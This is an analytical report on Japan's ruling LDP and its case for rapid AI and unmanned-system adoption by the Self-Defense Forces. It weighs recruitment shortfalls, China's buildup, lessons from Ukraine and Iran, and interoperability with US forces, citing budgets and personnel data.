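# LDP defense policymakers and the case for rapid AI adoption by Japan's Self-Defense Forces

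## Who in the LDP wants faster adoption of military AI, and what have they asked for?

The policy bodies of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), Japan's ruling conservative party, send the government written proposals before major defense decisions. Since 2022 the lawmakers who run those bodies have pressed for larger budgets and new weapons for the Self-Defense Forces (SDF), Japan's armed forces. In their latest proposal, from June 2026, they put artificial intelligence (AI) and unmanned assets near the front. The Defense Ministry uses "unmanned assets" to mean air, surface, underwater and ground vehicles with no crew aboard, whether remotely piloted or autonomous. Advocates give three main reasons for moving fast: the SDF attract too few recruits, China's armed forces are growing, and Japan has to keep pace with its ally, the United States.

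The central figure is Itsunori Onodera, who chaired the party's Research Commission on Security in both 2022 and 2026. He was Japan's 12th, 17th and 18th defense minister, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Four other LDP politicians made the case for faster adoption while serving as defense minister. Nobuo Kishi was minister when the party delivered its 2022 proposal. Minoru Kihara, now chief cabinet secretary, was minister in July 2024, when the ministry published its first AI policy. Gen Nakatani succeeded him and was in office when the ministry issued its 2025 guideline on AI in weapons. Shinjiro Koizumi has been minister since October 2025.

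Journalists and critics often call such politicians hawks, though they disagree with each other about a good deal. When the party's General Council discussed the defense proposal in April 2022, one member after another asked for changes because Japan's "exclusively defense-oriented policy" might have reached its limits. Under that postwar policy, Japan uses force only after an attack, and only the minimum it needs. Onodera answered that the policy would stay, according to a report in the Chinese outlet Huanqiu that cited Japan's Kyodo news agency (张, 2022, *日媒:“攻击能力”改“反击能力”,自民党批准安保建议,最快明日提交岸田*).

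### How a party proposal becomes policy

The proposals of 2022 and 2026 went through much the same process. The Research Commission on Security writes a draft. The party's policy council and then its General Council, the LDP's decision-making body, approve it. Party representatives hand the text to the prime minister, who normally leads the LDP. Officials then write the government's own documents, which the cabinet adopts.

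In 2022 the party approved and submitted its proposal within about two weeks of having a draft. The Japan News' *LDP commission mulls stronger wording regarding China, Russia in defense documents* (2022) described the draft on April 13. Both party councils approved the text on April 26, and the party submitted it the next day. The cabinet adopted the resulting documents on December 16. This procedure doesn't bind the government to follow the party, but a proposal still carries weight because the people who approve it also supply the prime minister's majority, and because the party can campaign on it. The 2022 text was meant for both the government's review and the party's manifesto in that July's upper house election, according to The Diplomat's *Defense Panel Within Japan’s Ruling Party Urges Tokyo to Acquire ‘Counterattack Capability’* (2022).

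Coalition partners also influence the text. The LDP chose the term "counterstrike capabilities" over "enemy base attack capability" in 2022 partly to placate Komeito, then its junior partner, as The Japan Times (2022) reported. Its current partner, the Japan Innovation Party, instead wants to go further than the LDP on nuclear policy.

### Missiles and money in 2022

The LDP's April 2022 proposal mainly called for Japan to acquire missiles able to hit enemy bases and command centers, and to raise defense spending to 2% of gross domestic product (GDP) within five years, about twice the customary level. The party wanted the missiles because China and North Korea were deploying hypersonic weapons and missiles that change course in flight, and it concluded that interceptors alone might not be enough to protect the country. The Japan Times calculated that the 2% target would require almost 11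 trillion yen a year, compared with a record 5.4 trillion in the budget at the time.

AI and unmanned systems had little place in the LDP's public case for the proposal. The Japan Times quoted the proposal at length but mentioned neither. Grevatt did not mention them either in *Japan's ruling party proposes defence strategy revisions*, although his publication, the defense journal Janes, had obtained a copy. He reported counterstrike, the 2% target, and concerns about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, China's conduct in disputed waters, and North Korean missiles. Press accounts reflect what the party pushed and reporters noticed, so the proposal may still include a passage on drones. But the coverage makes it hard to argue that the LDP campaigned for military AI in 2022.

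The government went further on unmanned systems than that campaign would suggest. In December 2022 the cabinet adopted what Japanese officials call the three security documents. *国家防衛戦略（概要）* (2022), from Japan's Ministry of Defense, sets out their hierarchy. The National Security Strategy is at the top and guides policy for about ten years on diplomacy, economic security, technology and cyber matters as well as defense. Below it, the National Defense Strategy sets the aims of defense and the means of reaching them. The Defense Buildup Program turns those aims into a five-year budget and quantities of major equipment. The LDP had asked the government to name the middle document "National Defense Strategy", after its American counterpart, and the government agreed.

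It also accepted the party's two main demands, with counterstrike missiles, a plan for 43 trillion yen over five years and the 2% target. In the strategy it then named seven capabilities to build up first:

- stand-off defense, meaning missiles fired from beyond an enemy's reach
- integrated air and missile defense
- unmanned defense
- cross-domain operations, which join space, cyber and electromagnetic activity to fighting on land, at sea and in the air
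- command and control, and intelligence
- mobility, including the protection of civilians
- sustainability and resilience, chiefly ammunition, spare parts and hardened facilities

Unmanned defense seems to have reached this list through the bureaucracy. It was already one of seven "pillars" in slides that the Cabinet Secretariat published from an expert panel that met before the cabinet decision. In the strategy, the government also promised to rebuild Japan's defenses with a focus on "opponent capabilities and new ways of warfare" (the Foreign Ministry's English version). "New ways of warfare" later became the advocates' slogan, and officials now use it for fighting that combines mass drones, missiles, AI-aided decisions and information operations.

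### The ministry's AI policy of July 2024

The 2022 list of seven priority capabilities included unmanned defense but left open what the SDF would use AI for. In July 2024, under Kihara, the Defense Ministry, not the LDP, issued a basic policy on promoting the use of AI. The ministry chose seven areas of use, which are separate from the 2022 capabilities. The first is detecting and identifying targets, where software searches radar returns or satellite images for objects that a human analyst might miss or find too late. The others are intelligence gathering and analysis, command and control, logistics, unmanned assets, cybersecurity, and office efficiency.

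Only some of this involves the use of force. A program that forecasts demand for spare parts or drafts routine paperwork raises few of the questions that a target-recognition system does, and the SDF could adopt it sooner. Politicians who speak of "introducing AI" seldom make this distinction, but how fast the SDF should move depends a good deal on which of the seven areas they mean.

The ministry acknowledged that AI copes poorly with unprecedented situations because it learns from existing data, and that its output can contain errors and bias. The ministry concluded that AI should support human judgment and that people must stay involved. The difficulty with unprecedented situations matters more to a military than to an office that processes the same kind of document every day, because an enemy has every reason to do something that the training data do not contain. Japan also has little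 combat data of its own to train on, since the SDF have never fought a war.

### The June 2026 proposal

The government had written the 2022 strategies to last about a decade, but Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who took office in October 2025, chose to revise all three by the end of 2026. The Defense Ministry started before the party did. Koizumi heads an internal headquarters for the transformation of defense capability, which first met on October 24, 2025, and took up "new ways of warfare" at its third meeting on December 18, according to ministry slides. An outside panel had already advised the ministry in September 2025, while Nakatani was minister, to press on with the seven capabilities and change the composition of the forces (Japan's Ministry of Defense, *「防衛力の抜本的強化に関する有識者会議」報告書*, 2025).

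In a draft proposal that became public in May 2026, the LDP urged the government to deploy interceptor drones faster, according to a Kyodo report relayed in Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP drafts proposal to revise key security documents* (2026). These small aircraft chase and destroy incoming drones, so the defender doesn't have to fire an expensive missile at a cheap target. The General Council adopted the proposal on June 9, according to Jiji Press' *LDP Adopts Proposal on Revision of 3 Key Security Documents*, and the party submitted it on June 24.

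Besides interceptors, the party asked for large numbers of drones, other uncrewed vehicles, AI, and enough stocks for the SDF to keep fighting for a year or longer. A Japanese blogger's summary, *LDP Promotes Revision of Three Security Documents* (2026), also lists submarines with vertical missile launchers. It notes that the party proposed no change to the three non-nuclear principles, under which Japan does not possess or make nuclear weapons or allow them into the country. The Japan Innovation Party submitted its own paper the same day, asking for a "realistic review" of those principles.

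Jiji Press' *LDP, JIP Submit Proposals on National Security Paper Revision* reported that the LDP demanded that the government complete the transformation of Japan's defenses within five years. The party named no spending target for Japan and only cited those of other countries. NATO members aim to raise their defense spending to 3.5% of GDP by 2035, South Korea wants to reach 3.5% as early as possible, and Australia is aiming for 3% by 2033. In 2022, by contrast, the LDP had led its campaign with a spending figure. One blogger attributes the change to the party's failure to find a workable source of revenue. Ryoichi Oriki, a former chief of the SDF's Joint Staff, thought the omission mattered. He argued that stating a share of GDP would make Japan's intentions clear, provided the government had worked out how it would raise the money and over how many years.

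Oriki spoke to the Nikkei newspaper, which asked three specialists about the proposal the day after its adoption (飛田, 尾方 and 大山, 2026, *自民党の安保提言｢今すぐ実行必要｣｢安定財源を｣ 日米有識者に聞く*). Ken Jimbo, a professor at Keio University, said the proposal's main pillar was a qualitative change in the way of fighting, built on AI, unmanned systems and networks. He singled out a live picture of the battlefield and drones that the SDF could accept losing in large numbers ("attritable" drones). He described the second pillar as endurance, meaning more ammunition, parts, fuel and factory capacity, so that no opponent concludes Japan would give way in a long war.

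Jimbo's argument for AI is based on the speed of decision-making. He said Ukraine uses a range of technologies to track the battlefield and passes the most effective methods to its units within days. To do the same, Japan would need to change both what equipment it buys and how it buys it. He wanted procurement rules that let start-ups and venture capital into the defense industry, since a purchasing system built around a few large contractors would make it hard to revise a drone every few weeks.

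The other two specialists emphasized different points. Grant Newsham, a retired US Marine colonel at the Center for Security Policy in Washington, agreed that the party had understood how war changed after Russia's invasion, and he wanted every item carried out at once. But he singled out for praise wording that he took as a hint at nuclear-powered submarines, and he proposed doubling the size of the maritime and air branches. Oriki supported using AI to analyze information and speed up command, but complained that the debate about drones had focused on the battlefield and neglected the defense of power plants and other infrastructure at home. Jimbo's reading is therefore one informed view of a long document that also includes much conventional rearmament. The contrast with 2022 still supports his reading, because this time AI and drones appeared in nearly every account of what the party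 wanted.

It is less certain how far the party led. "New ways of warfare" was on the agenda of Koizumi's headquarters five months before the LDP draft appeared, and a government panel of outside experts had begun discussions in April. The Cabinet Secretariat's *総合的な国力から安全保障を考える有識者会議（第１回）議事要旨* (2026) lists Takaichi, Kihara and Koizumi as present at the panel's first meeting, and Yutaka Matsuo, a prominent AI researcher, as one of its members. On this subject, the party seems to have given political backing to ideas already moving through the ministry more than it originated them.

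### The draft program and the state of the revision

In August 2026, Japan's Ministry of Defense reviewed its progress under the 2022 documents. It judged that the buildup was advancing steadily overall, but that changes at home and abroad called for more. On August 31 it requested 8.9 trillion yen for the next fiscal year, barely above the previous year's 8.8 trillion. The request was provisional, and Yamaguchi (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Japan to beef up its defense with drones, AI and missiles* that the total would be much higher once the cabinet had approved the new strategy.

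Two weeks later, on September 16, people familiar with the matter described a preliminary draft of the new Defense Buildup Program to Kyodo. The Defense Ministry was considering a target of some 52,000 unmanned systems over five years from fiscal 2027. According to Kyodo's English report, published in Japan Today as *Japan mulls 52,000 unmanned systems target in 5-year defense buildup*, about 50,000 of them would be aircraft. Some 10,000 of these would be for long-range attacks on ground targets, around 1,300 for anti-ship defense, and about 7,500 for intelligence and surveillance. The report gives no purpose for the remaining aircraft, roughly 31,000. CCTV News' *日本防卫计划草案披露* (2026), a Chinese state television account of the same leak, adds about 200 underwater vehicles for tasks that include laying mines and launching long-range missiles.

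Kyodo's figures also show a shift in the balance between missiles and machines. The sources gave amounts for the draft and compared them with the current program, so the current program's amounts for the two capabilities below are calculated by division.

| Item | Current program, fiscal 2023–2027 | Draft program, fiscal 2027–2031 |
|---|---|---|
| All defense spending | 43 trillion yen | 70–80 trillion yen (officials' estimate) |
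| Stand-off weapons, including long-range missiles | about 4.5 trillion yen | over 9 trillion yen |
| AI and unmanned defense | about 1.2 trillion yen | about 7 trillion yen |

Under the current program, unmanned defense receives about a quarter as much as stand-off missiles and less than 3% of the total. Under the draft, it would receive more than three-quarters as much as the missiles and between 9% and 10% of the total. Kyodo's sources combine AI and unmanned systems in a single line, so the figures don't show how much would pay for software and how much for airframes, or how autonomous the planned 50,000 drones would be.

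Other parts of the draft match the party's requests. The ministry would set aside about 10 trillion yen to prepare for a prolonged war, with enough ammunition, missiles and fuel for a year of fighting, and the program's five years coincide with the LDP's deadline. But Kyodo noted that a total of 70 to 80 trillion yen raises the question of how a heavily indebted state would pay, which the party had left open in June.

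On November 11 the government took its plans back to the LDP, at a joint meeting of the Research Commission on Security and the party's National Defense Division. Jiji Press's *Japan to Feature Denial Capabilities in Security Documents* (2026) reported that officials intend to make "denial capabilities" a key principle of the new documents, meaning forces that convince an adversary it would suffer heavy losses in an invasion. Jiji also expected the documents to cover new ways of warfare with AI and drones, and said officials would seek to strengthen arms production in peacetime. The cabinet had not adopted the documents by early December. On December 5, *日本拟年内修订“安保三文件”* (李, 2026), published on a Chinese state news site, still described the revision as something Japan planned to finish by the end of the year.

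## Can AI and unmanned systems make up for the shortage of recruits?

The demographic argument for military AI is that Japan has fewer young people each year, so the SDF miss their recruitment targets. If they keep missing them, the argument goes, the force will shrink, and machines will have to take over some of the work that people do now.

When Defense Minister Minoru Kihara presented the ministry's AI policy in July 2024, he said that with the population shrinking and aging, it was "vital to harness digital technologies and efficiently utilize human resources", according to the Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Kihara on Tuesday, July 2, 2024*. The ministry went further in *Transformation of Defense Capabilities*, a briefing dated June 8, 2026, where it wrote that a reduction in SDF personnel was "unavoidable in the mid- to long-term" and that keeping the organization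 at its current size would become unrealistic.

By November the government was moving to cut the SDF's authorized strength (its maximum number of uniformed posts). It hoped to make up the difference with AI-based command systems, more drones, base mergers and private contractors, according to Seoul Shinmun's *日 자위대 정원 감축 추진… AI로 전력 보완* (2026).

### The size of the shortage

The SDF recruit mainly from people aged 18 to 32. Japan had about 17.3 million of them in fiscal 2024, roughly as many as it had aged 18 to 26 in 1994, so the Ministry of Defense offset three decades of decline by raising the age limit in 2018. The ministry expects the group to shrink to 15.5 million in 2035 and 12.8 million in 2045. Competition for recruits has also grown. Employers offered 1.28 jobs for every high school graduate seeking work in 2014 and 3.7 in 2024, and over the same decade applications to the SDF fell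 from about 106,000 to 62,000. These figures come from the ministry's *人的基盤強化をめぐる課題* (2026), a February paper on personnel.

The table below combines figures from that paper, the ministry's March 2026 progress report on personnel, and *Japan’s Self-Defense Force Recruitment Falls Far Short of 2023 Target*, from nippon.com. The latest strength figure is from *自衛官 ２２万人割れ* (2026) in Shimbun Akahata, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, which used ministry data. Authorized strength was about 247,000 throughout. The 2022 target and the rounded strength figures are calculated from percentages.

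| Fiscal year (April to March) | Target | Recruits | Share of target | Early departures | Actual strength | Posts filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 17,800 | 11,758 | 66% | about 6,170 | about 228,000 | 92.2% |
| 2023 | 19,598 | 9,959 | 51% | about 6,260 | about 223,000 | 90.4% |
| 2024 | 14,852 | 9,724 | 65% | about 5,620 | about 220,000 | 89.1% |
| 2025 | 15,430 | 11,177 | 72% | fewer than in 2024 | 217,701 | 88.1% |

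The share of the target met is a poor measure of how well recruiting is going. It rose from 51% to 65% in fiscal 2024 even though fewer people joined, because the ministry had cut the target by almost 5,000. The actual number of personnel is a better measure. It fell every year, and in fiscal 2025 it dropped below 220,000 for the first time since 1981.

The shortage is also most severe in the lowest ranks, where the SDF had filled only 60.7% of posts at the end of fiscal 2024, down from 80.7% four years earlier. By comparison, it had filled 98.3% of posts for sergeants and other non-commissioned officers and 92.8% of officers' posts. About half of those who leave early do so within five years of joining.

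### What the recovery of 2025 does to the argument

In June 2026 Shinjiro Koizumi announced that 11,177 people had joined in fiscal 2025, up 1,453, or 14.9%. He credited better pay and living conditions, new lifetime career plans and the work of recruiters, according to the ministry's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Tuesday, June 16, 2026*. The ministry had created or raised more than 30 allowances in the fiscal 2025 budget, and it was converting shared barracks into private rooms.

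A minister has an interest in crediting his own measures, but a weak job market can't explain the rise, since high school graduates still had plenty of job offers. About nine-tenths of the increase came through the two entry routes that supply the lowest ranks, where the SDF's personnel shortage is worst.

This weakens the ministry's most alarming forecast. Its officials calculated in February that the force would shrink from 220,000 to about 180,000 in 2035 and 130,000 in 2045. They started from recruitment in fiscal 2024, the lowest in the table, reduced it in line with the number of young people, and left out any effect of better pay. They called the result a mechanical estimate that could move up or down. One year later, recruitment was already 15% above their starting point.

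The SDF nevertheless shrank by about 2,400 people in fiscal 2025, because they also lose people who reach retirement age or finish fixed terms. Setting aside smaller flows such as rehired veterans, about 13,500 people must have left. The SDF would have needed to recruit that many to avoid shrinking, which is fewer than the ministry's target of 15,430. Better recruiting could therefore plausibly maintain the force's size for a few years, but this would become harder as the population shrinks. To hire 11,177 people in 2045, the SDF would have to attract a share of young people more than a third larger than in 2025.

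The word "unavoidable" is therefore too strong given the figures, at least for the next decade. The ministry's more modest conclusion in the February paper, that personnel measures alone will not be enough, is better supported.

### How many people does SHIELD need?

Whether unmanned systems can make up for the shortage of recruits depends on the type of system. The ministry's main project is SHIELD (Synchronized, Hybrid, Integrated and Enhanced Littoral Defense), a planned layered coastal defense built from unmanned assets. Officials justify it partly by population decline. They allocated 100.1 billion yen to it in the fiscal 2026 budget and aim to have it in place in fiscal 2027, according to the ministry's *Direction of Defense Capability Transformation (2)* (2026).

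SHIELD is to combine unmanned aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles that gather intelligence, find targets, attack and support other forces, along with small interceptors to guard radar sites. Crews would fire stand-off missiles at an invasion fleet from afar. Unmanned systems would take the lead closer in, where crewed ships and aircraft would be in most danger. All of this depends on a communications network that keeps working under attack.

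The ministry gave no staffing figure in that presentation, but some people would have to operate the vehicles, and others would have to charge, arm and repair them and guard the places where they are stored. The ministry notes that more drones also mean more radio interference, so specialists have to allocate frequencies. *Japan Moves to Institutionalize Drone Warfare as Manpower Shortfalls Deepen* (2026), an article from The Diplomat, reported that the Ground SDF had about 1,200 unmanned systems in March 2025 and opened two offices to manage such equipment in April 2026, with 13 staff between them. According to the ministry's August 2026 review, even a complete SHIELD would have only several thousand unmanned assets, but the draft buildup program would multiply that number.

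The number of people needed depends above all on how many drones one person can control. In *戦争と技術進歩* (2026), Keishi Ono of the National Institute for Defense Studies, the Defense Ministry's research institute, pointed out that a light show in Riyadh flew 15,947 drones at once, but that in the war in Ukraine each drone still needs its own operator.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the SDF own 3,000 drones and keep 300 in use around the clock, with four shifts of operators. Another 300 people maintain, supply and guard the fleet. The drones allow the SDF to close 1,000 posts on ships and patrol aircraft. If each operator controls *r* drones, the SDF need 1,200/*r* operators, and the net reduction in personnel is 1,000 − 300 − 1,200/*r*.

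| Drones per operator | Operators | All drone staff | Effect on total personnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 500 more |
| 2 | 600 | 900 | 100 fewer |
| 10 | 120 | 420 | 580 fewer |
| 100 | 12 | 312 | 688 fewer |

At today's ratio of drones to operators, the drones would make the shortage worse. The SDF would break even on staffing at just under two drones per operator. Going from 10 to 100 would save few additional people, because by then most of the staff are mechanics and guards. The savings come from giving the drones more autonomy, which is why AI matters to the demographic argument. One person can't supervise ten drones unless software does most of the flying and searching.

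The example also assumes that the SDF close 1,000 posts. If they buy drones for a new task, such as mass attacks on ships, and keep all their existing equipment, they need extra people at any ratio. In its budget request for fiscal 2027, the ministry wants unmanned assets to take over functions of crewed ones, but it lists this aim after limiting casualties, intercepting drones cheaply and absorbing enemy fire. Meanwhile, the Maritime SDF are expanding their crewed fleet under the current program, adding four destroyers besides those that replace older ships.

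Automating work the SDF already do is a surer way to reduce the need for recruits. MTV Lebanon's *Japan's military to spend on AI, automation, perks to combat recruitment crisis* reported that in August 2024 the ministry requested 18 billion yen for AI surveillance of bases and 314 billion yen for three highly automated warships that need 90 sailors each, less than half the usual crew. Each ship would free more than 90 sailors, however drone technology develops. AI surveillance could reduce guard duty, which would help most if the junior ranks now do much of it.

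AI may also reduce the staff needed at headquarters. Ono, drawing on the American attack on Iran, compared a targeting staff of about 200 people using AI with one of 2,000 working without it. Japan has only just begun to deploy long-range missiles and probably has no targeting staff that large, so AI would mostly spare it from recruiting one. Its procurement agency has commissioned the electronics company Fujitsu to develop an "AI staff officer", a group of cooperating AI programs meant to speed up decisions and reduce the number of people needed.

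### Objections from supporters of a stronger military

Some people who want Japan to rearm also doubt that AI and unmanned systems can make up for the shortage of recruits. Grant Newsham, a retired US Marine colonel, backs the LDP's proposal but disagrees with its supporters about personnel. He told the Nikkei newspaper in June 2026 that the response to the shortage should not focus on robots, AI and reorganization. He would instead make service in the SDF a well-paid and respected career, as in the United States, where veterans receive benefits for life.

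Ryoichi Oriki, the former chief of the Joint Staff, objected to simply calculating how many people the SDF can cut for a given number of drones. He said planners first have to decide how the SDF will fight and then work out where they need people. The SHIELD example supports his point, because the same 3,000 drones could require 500 more people or save almost 700. This is an argument against cutting posts because of a drone purchase, but not against buying the drones.

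The recruitment figures for 2025 are good evidence for Newsham, but his remedy has limits. In its *Policy Recommendation on Enhancing the Foundation for Human Resource Base* (2025), a study group at the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a private foundation in Tokyo, called it "overly optimistic" to think better treatment could suffice while the number of 18-year-olds was falling ever faster. The group also doubted that the state could match private employers' pay and conditions for long. A former administrative vice-minister of defense chairs the group, and several other members used to run personnel departments in the SDF. They know the problem firsthand, but they are hardly neutral about how much the state should spend on the SDF.

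The group published more detailed proposals in September 2026, in *新たな時代における国家安全保障モデル*. It blames the shortage in the lowest ranks on a recruiting system aimed at high school graduates, although about 85% of young people go on to higher education. It proposes a separate entry route for graduates of higher education, scholarships for students who promise to serve, a new pay scale and a special pension. It also asks the government to consider foreigners for some jobs on bases. It notes that Australia has admitted some New Zealand citizens to its forces since 2024 and has since added four other nationalities.

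The group estimates that scholarships of 100,000 yen a month for 10,000 students would cost 12 billion yen a year, less than an eighth of SHIELD's fiscal 2026 budget. If the students take four-year courses, about 2,500 would graduate each year, slightly more than the SDF's net loss of personnel in fiscal 2025. Some of them would have joined anyway, so the real gain would be smaller, but the comparison suggests that spending on recruitment can still do much to reduce the shortage.

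The same group backs AI, drones and outsourcing, and wants to keep uniformed personnel for work that only they can do. But it also says that more advanced equipment will require better-qualified junior personnel. The SDF could therefore need fewer recruits but have to compete for the people private companies want most.

In its August review, the ministry proposed pursuing better pay, unmanned systems, automation, reorganization and private contractors together rather than choosing among them. The Dai-ichi Life Research Institute's *日本の防衛と自衛隊* (2025) supports that approach using growth accounting, which splits a country's economic growth into contributions from labor, capital and productivity. If labor shrinks, the other two must grow to maintain output, and the institute applies the same reasoning to deterrence.

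It also argues that a country short of people must keep its casualties as low as possible, which may be the advocates' best point. Japan has about 32,000 reservists, some 70% of the authorized number, and only about 3,900 in the higher-readiness reserve meant to reinforce frontline units. The SDF would struggle to replace a lost ship's crew in a long war. A drone whose operator is somewhere safer could therefore be worth having, even if it needs as many people as the crewed equipment it replaces.

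## Do China's buildup and the US alliance require Japan to move quickly?

Population decline will change the SDF over decades, so advocates who want AI within a few years base their case more on China's military growth and the speed of US forces. In its August 2026 review, the Defense Ministry warned that continuing the 2022 plans might not be enough to maintain deterrence.

### What is known about China's military AI

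China's announced defense budget has reached about 1.91 trillion yuan. The ministry's March 2026 slides convert this to 40.1 trillion yen, more than four times Japan's 8.8 trillion. The US government thinks China spends far more, since the published figure leaves out research and development and other items.

Comparisons in yen exaggerate the recent growth of China's defense budget, however, because the yen has weakened. In yuan, it has grown by about 32% since 2022. Japan's has grown by about 69% in yen, from a much smaller base.

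China's weapons are stronger evidence. According to US Defense Department reports that the ministry cites, China's Rocket Force had at least 1,650 ballistic missiles in 2022 and 3,150 in 2025. China also builds about 120 J-20 stealth fighters a year. *持続的拒否と戦略縦深の新防衛戦略* (2026), from the Institute of Geoeconomics, a Tokyo think tank, notes that this adds roughly as many fighters every three years as the SDF has in total.

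None of these figures measures AI. Chinese military writers do expect a stage of "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI and autonomous machines shape how armies fight, and in October 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress to speed up work on unmanned, intelligent combat forces. The Pentagon's annual reports also describe a Chinese concept, multi-domain precision warfare, in which Chinese forces would use AI and large amounts of data to find and strike weak points in the US military's networks. This is good evidence of what China wants, but it doesn't show how well China's AI systems work.

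In its June 2026 briefing, the ministry wrote that China is developing and deploying stealthy attack drones, is working on "mothership" aircraft that release smaller drones, and makes more commercial drones than any other country. But it said the Chinese military mainly uses its drones for reconnaissance and early warning. It said only that China "may increasingly" use swarms of cheap drones to overwhelm defenses.

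The Defense Science and Technology Board, which advises the ministry but doesn't speak for it, went further in *防衛科学技術委員会レポート（AI）* (2026), writing that the United States and China lead in using AI to control swarms and identify targets. It cited no tests or combat results for China. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders have little to judge its software by. The board also found no fatal technical gap between Japan and other countries in general-purpose drones, and considered mass production Japan's main weakness.

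The case based on China's buildup is therefore strong for missiles and aircraft, where the evidence is firm, but weaker for AI, where much of it is expectation. Advocates can still argue that Japan needs AI and drones however capable China's AI is, because Japan can't match China ship for ship and needs cheaper ways to stop a larger force.

### What the ministry learned from Ukraine

Ukraine is the ministry's main example of such a defense. Russia launches missiles with many cheap drones, which use up the defender's interceptors. Ukraine's air force said it shot down 9,588 drones and 119 missiles in November 2025.

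Ukraine also uses drones, satellites and troops' reports to follow the battlefield. Its Delta system combines this information, so that when a soldier enters a target on a screen, other units can see it and the software assigns a suitable weapon, according to the ministry's English-language presentation from March 2026.

The third lesson is that equipment changes quickly. Ukrainian units that buy directly from manufacturers can send feedback within one or two days and receive new equipment within one or two weeks. If designs go out of date in months, a large stockpile of drones bought today could be obsolete before a war starts. Japan would do better to build factories that can change models quickly and to buy in small batches. The Institute of Geoeconomics similarly proposes that the SDF use up drones in peacetime training, which would give manufacturers steady orders and a reason to improve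 their designs.

The last lesson is that stopping a drone can cost far more than launching one. The ministry's August review puts a Russian Shahed-136 attack drone at about $35,000 and a Patriot interceptor at about $4.9 million, or 140 times as much. The table below applies these prices to an attack by 100 drones, which would cost the attacker $3.5 million. It assumes that every Patriot hits, and it uses an invented price of $20,000 in small interceptor drones for each attack drone stopped, including misses.

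| Stopped by interceptor drones | Stopped by Patriots | Defender's cost | Compared with attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $490 million | 140 times |
| 80 | 20 | $99.6 million | 28 times |
| 95 | 5 | $26.4 million | 7.5 times |
| 100 | 0 | $2 million | 0.6 times |

Even when cheap interceptors stop 80 of 100 drones, nearly all the money goes on the other 20. Interceptor drones therefore need to be reliable as well as cheap. *Japan joins the global craze to field interceptor drones* (Chavez, 2026) reported that Japan expects to install them by 2027 near radar sites, bases, ships and other critical locations.

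The ratio of 140 can mislead, though, because a defender also has to consider what the drone would have destroyed. An F-35B fighter costs Japan 24.2 billion yen in the fiscal 2026 budget, or about $150 million. That would buy about 30 Patriots, so firing one to save a parked fighter is well worth the money. Running out of Patriots is the more serious problem. The ministry cites an estimate that US forces used between 1,060 and 1,430 of them in the first 39 days of the war with Iran, and no country can replace that many quickly.

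### Do these lessons apply to islands?

Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine fly only tens of kilometers. That range suits a land front where two armies face each other, but Japan would have to defend across longer distances. Yonaguni, its westernmost island, is about 110 kilometers from Taiwan, and Okinawa's main island is more than 600 kilometers from mainland China. Such drones could help defend a beach after a landing, but they couldn't stop an invasion fleet far out at sea.

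The lesson about cheap long-range drones applies better, because they can cross the sea. Ukraine's success with unmanned boats, which have sunk several Russian warships, is also more relevant. An invader has to bring its troops by ship or aircraft, and ships are large, slow targets with no cover at sea. SHIELD, the planned coastal defense, is meant to exploit this weakness.

But distance also makes drone warfare harder for Japan. Its current drones are mostly short-range types for gathering intelligence, and in August the ministry admitted that it had not begun buying attack drones to use alongside its long-range missiles. Over open water, drones need satellites or relay aircraft to stay in contact. Ukrainian troops can get new drones by road, while a garrison on a small island might have to fight with whatever drones it had on the first day.

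Japan's regulations also slow it down. The Institute of Geoeconomics wants the government to set up test areas, including some at sea, where the Defense Ministry could approve drone flights without waiting for the ministries that control aviation and radio. That would shorten the time between updates at little expense.

The institute accepts that a war in the Indo-Pacific might look different from the one in Ukraine. It still sees a risk that a war over islands would be long, because missiles and drones let each side keep fighting while losing fewer people. This seems plausible, but it is at least as strong an argument for stockpiles and protected factories as for AI.

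### The war with Iran and the speed of US forces

The alliance argument is more directly about AI. The US military uses the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, to combine data and suggest targets. A US intelligence official told Congress in May 2025 that Maven had cut the time between detecting and attacking a target from hours to minutes. The ministry quoted this in August and warned that Japan could fall behind its opponents in the speed and accuracy of decisions, and that a gap could open between the SDF and US forces.

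On September 4, the ministry published its analysis of the US-Israeli war with Iran, which began in February 2026. The ministry concluded that US forces had sped up their decisions and become much more efficient by using AI to choose targets and means of attack. Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026) quoted a ministry official warning that cooperation with the United States would be difficult if the SDF couldn't keep up. The ministry wanted the SDF to make the most of AI while maintaining "human involvement," the government's phrase for keeping people responsible for decisions about force.

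The official did not say how far behind the SDF are or which joint operations would fail, and the ministry was seeking a larger budget at the time. The warning is still plausible for some tasks. If a US satellite finds a warship and a Japanese battery has to fire at it, delay matters because the ship keeps moving.

Suppose it takes an hour to process and pass on the data and another hour for Japanese commanders to approve the attack. A ship moving at 20 knots would travel about 74 kilometers in those two hours. If AI cuts the first step to five minutes, the ship would still travel about 40 kilometers. Faster software wouldn't shorten the approval step, so to reduce the delay further, Japan would have to decide in advance who may approve which attacks.

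Striking targets faster also uses up ammunition faster. US forces struck more than 1,250 targets in the first 48 hours of the war, according to a US fact sheet cited in a Maritime SDF column from March 2026. The column's author argued that better information and precision had let US forces attack more targets, which made the fighting more intense. People once expected precision to let a military win with fewer strikes. If Japan speeds up its targeting without buying more missiles, it may run out of them sooner.

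In the same war, Iran kept resisting far stronger opponents by using drones, the depth of its territory and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. The ministry concluded that Japan should look for ways to use the surrounding sea to similar effect, according to a report by Japan's Mainichi newspaper relayed in Huanqiu. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *The Case for Underground Defense* argues that Japan has relied too much on the experience of US forces, which usually have superior strength and fight far from home. Iran's resistance suggests that surviving the first attacks can matter as much as making the fastest decisions.

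### What shared speed requires

Interoperability means Japanese and US forces can share data and act together at the same speed. AI is only one part of this. In its March presentation, the ministry set out a layered system. The bottom layer consists of the sensors that find targets and the weapons that hit them. A network of satellites, ground cables and high-altitude aircraft connects them. A shared store of data sits above that, and AI tools for commanders are at the top.

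If one of the lower layers fails, the AI tools can do little. The ministry acknowledged in August that its networks and cloud computing still had problems. It also wants front-line units to have computers that can run AI locally when an enemy cuts their connections.

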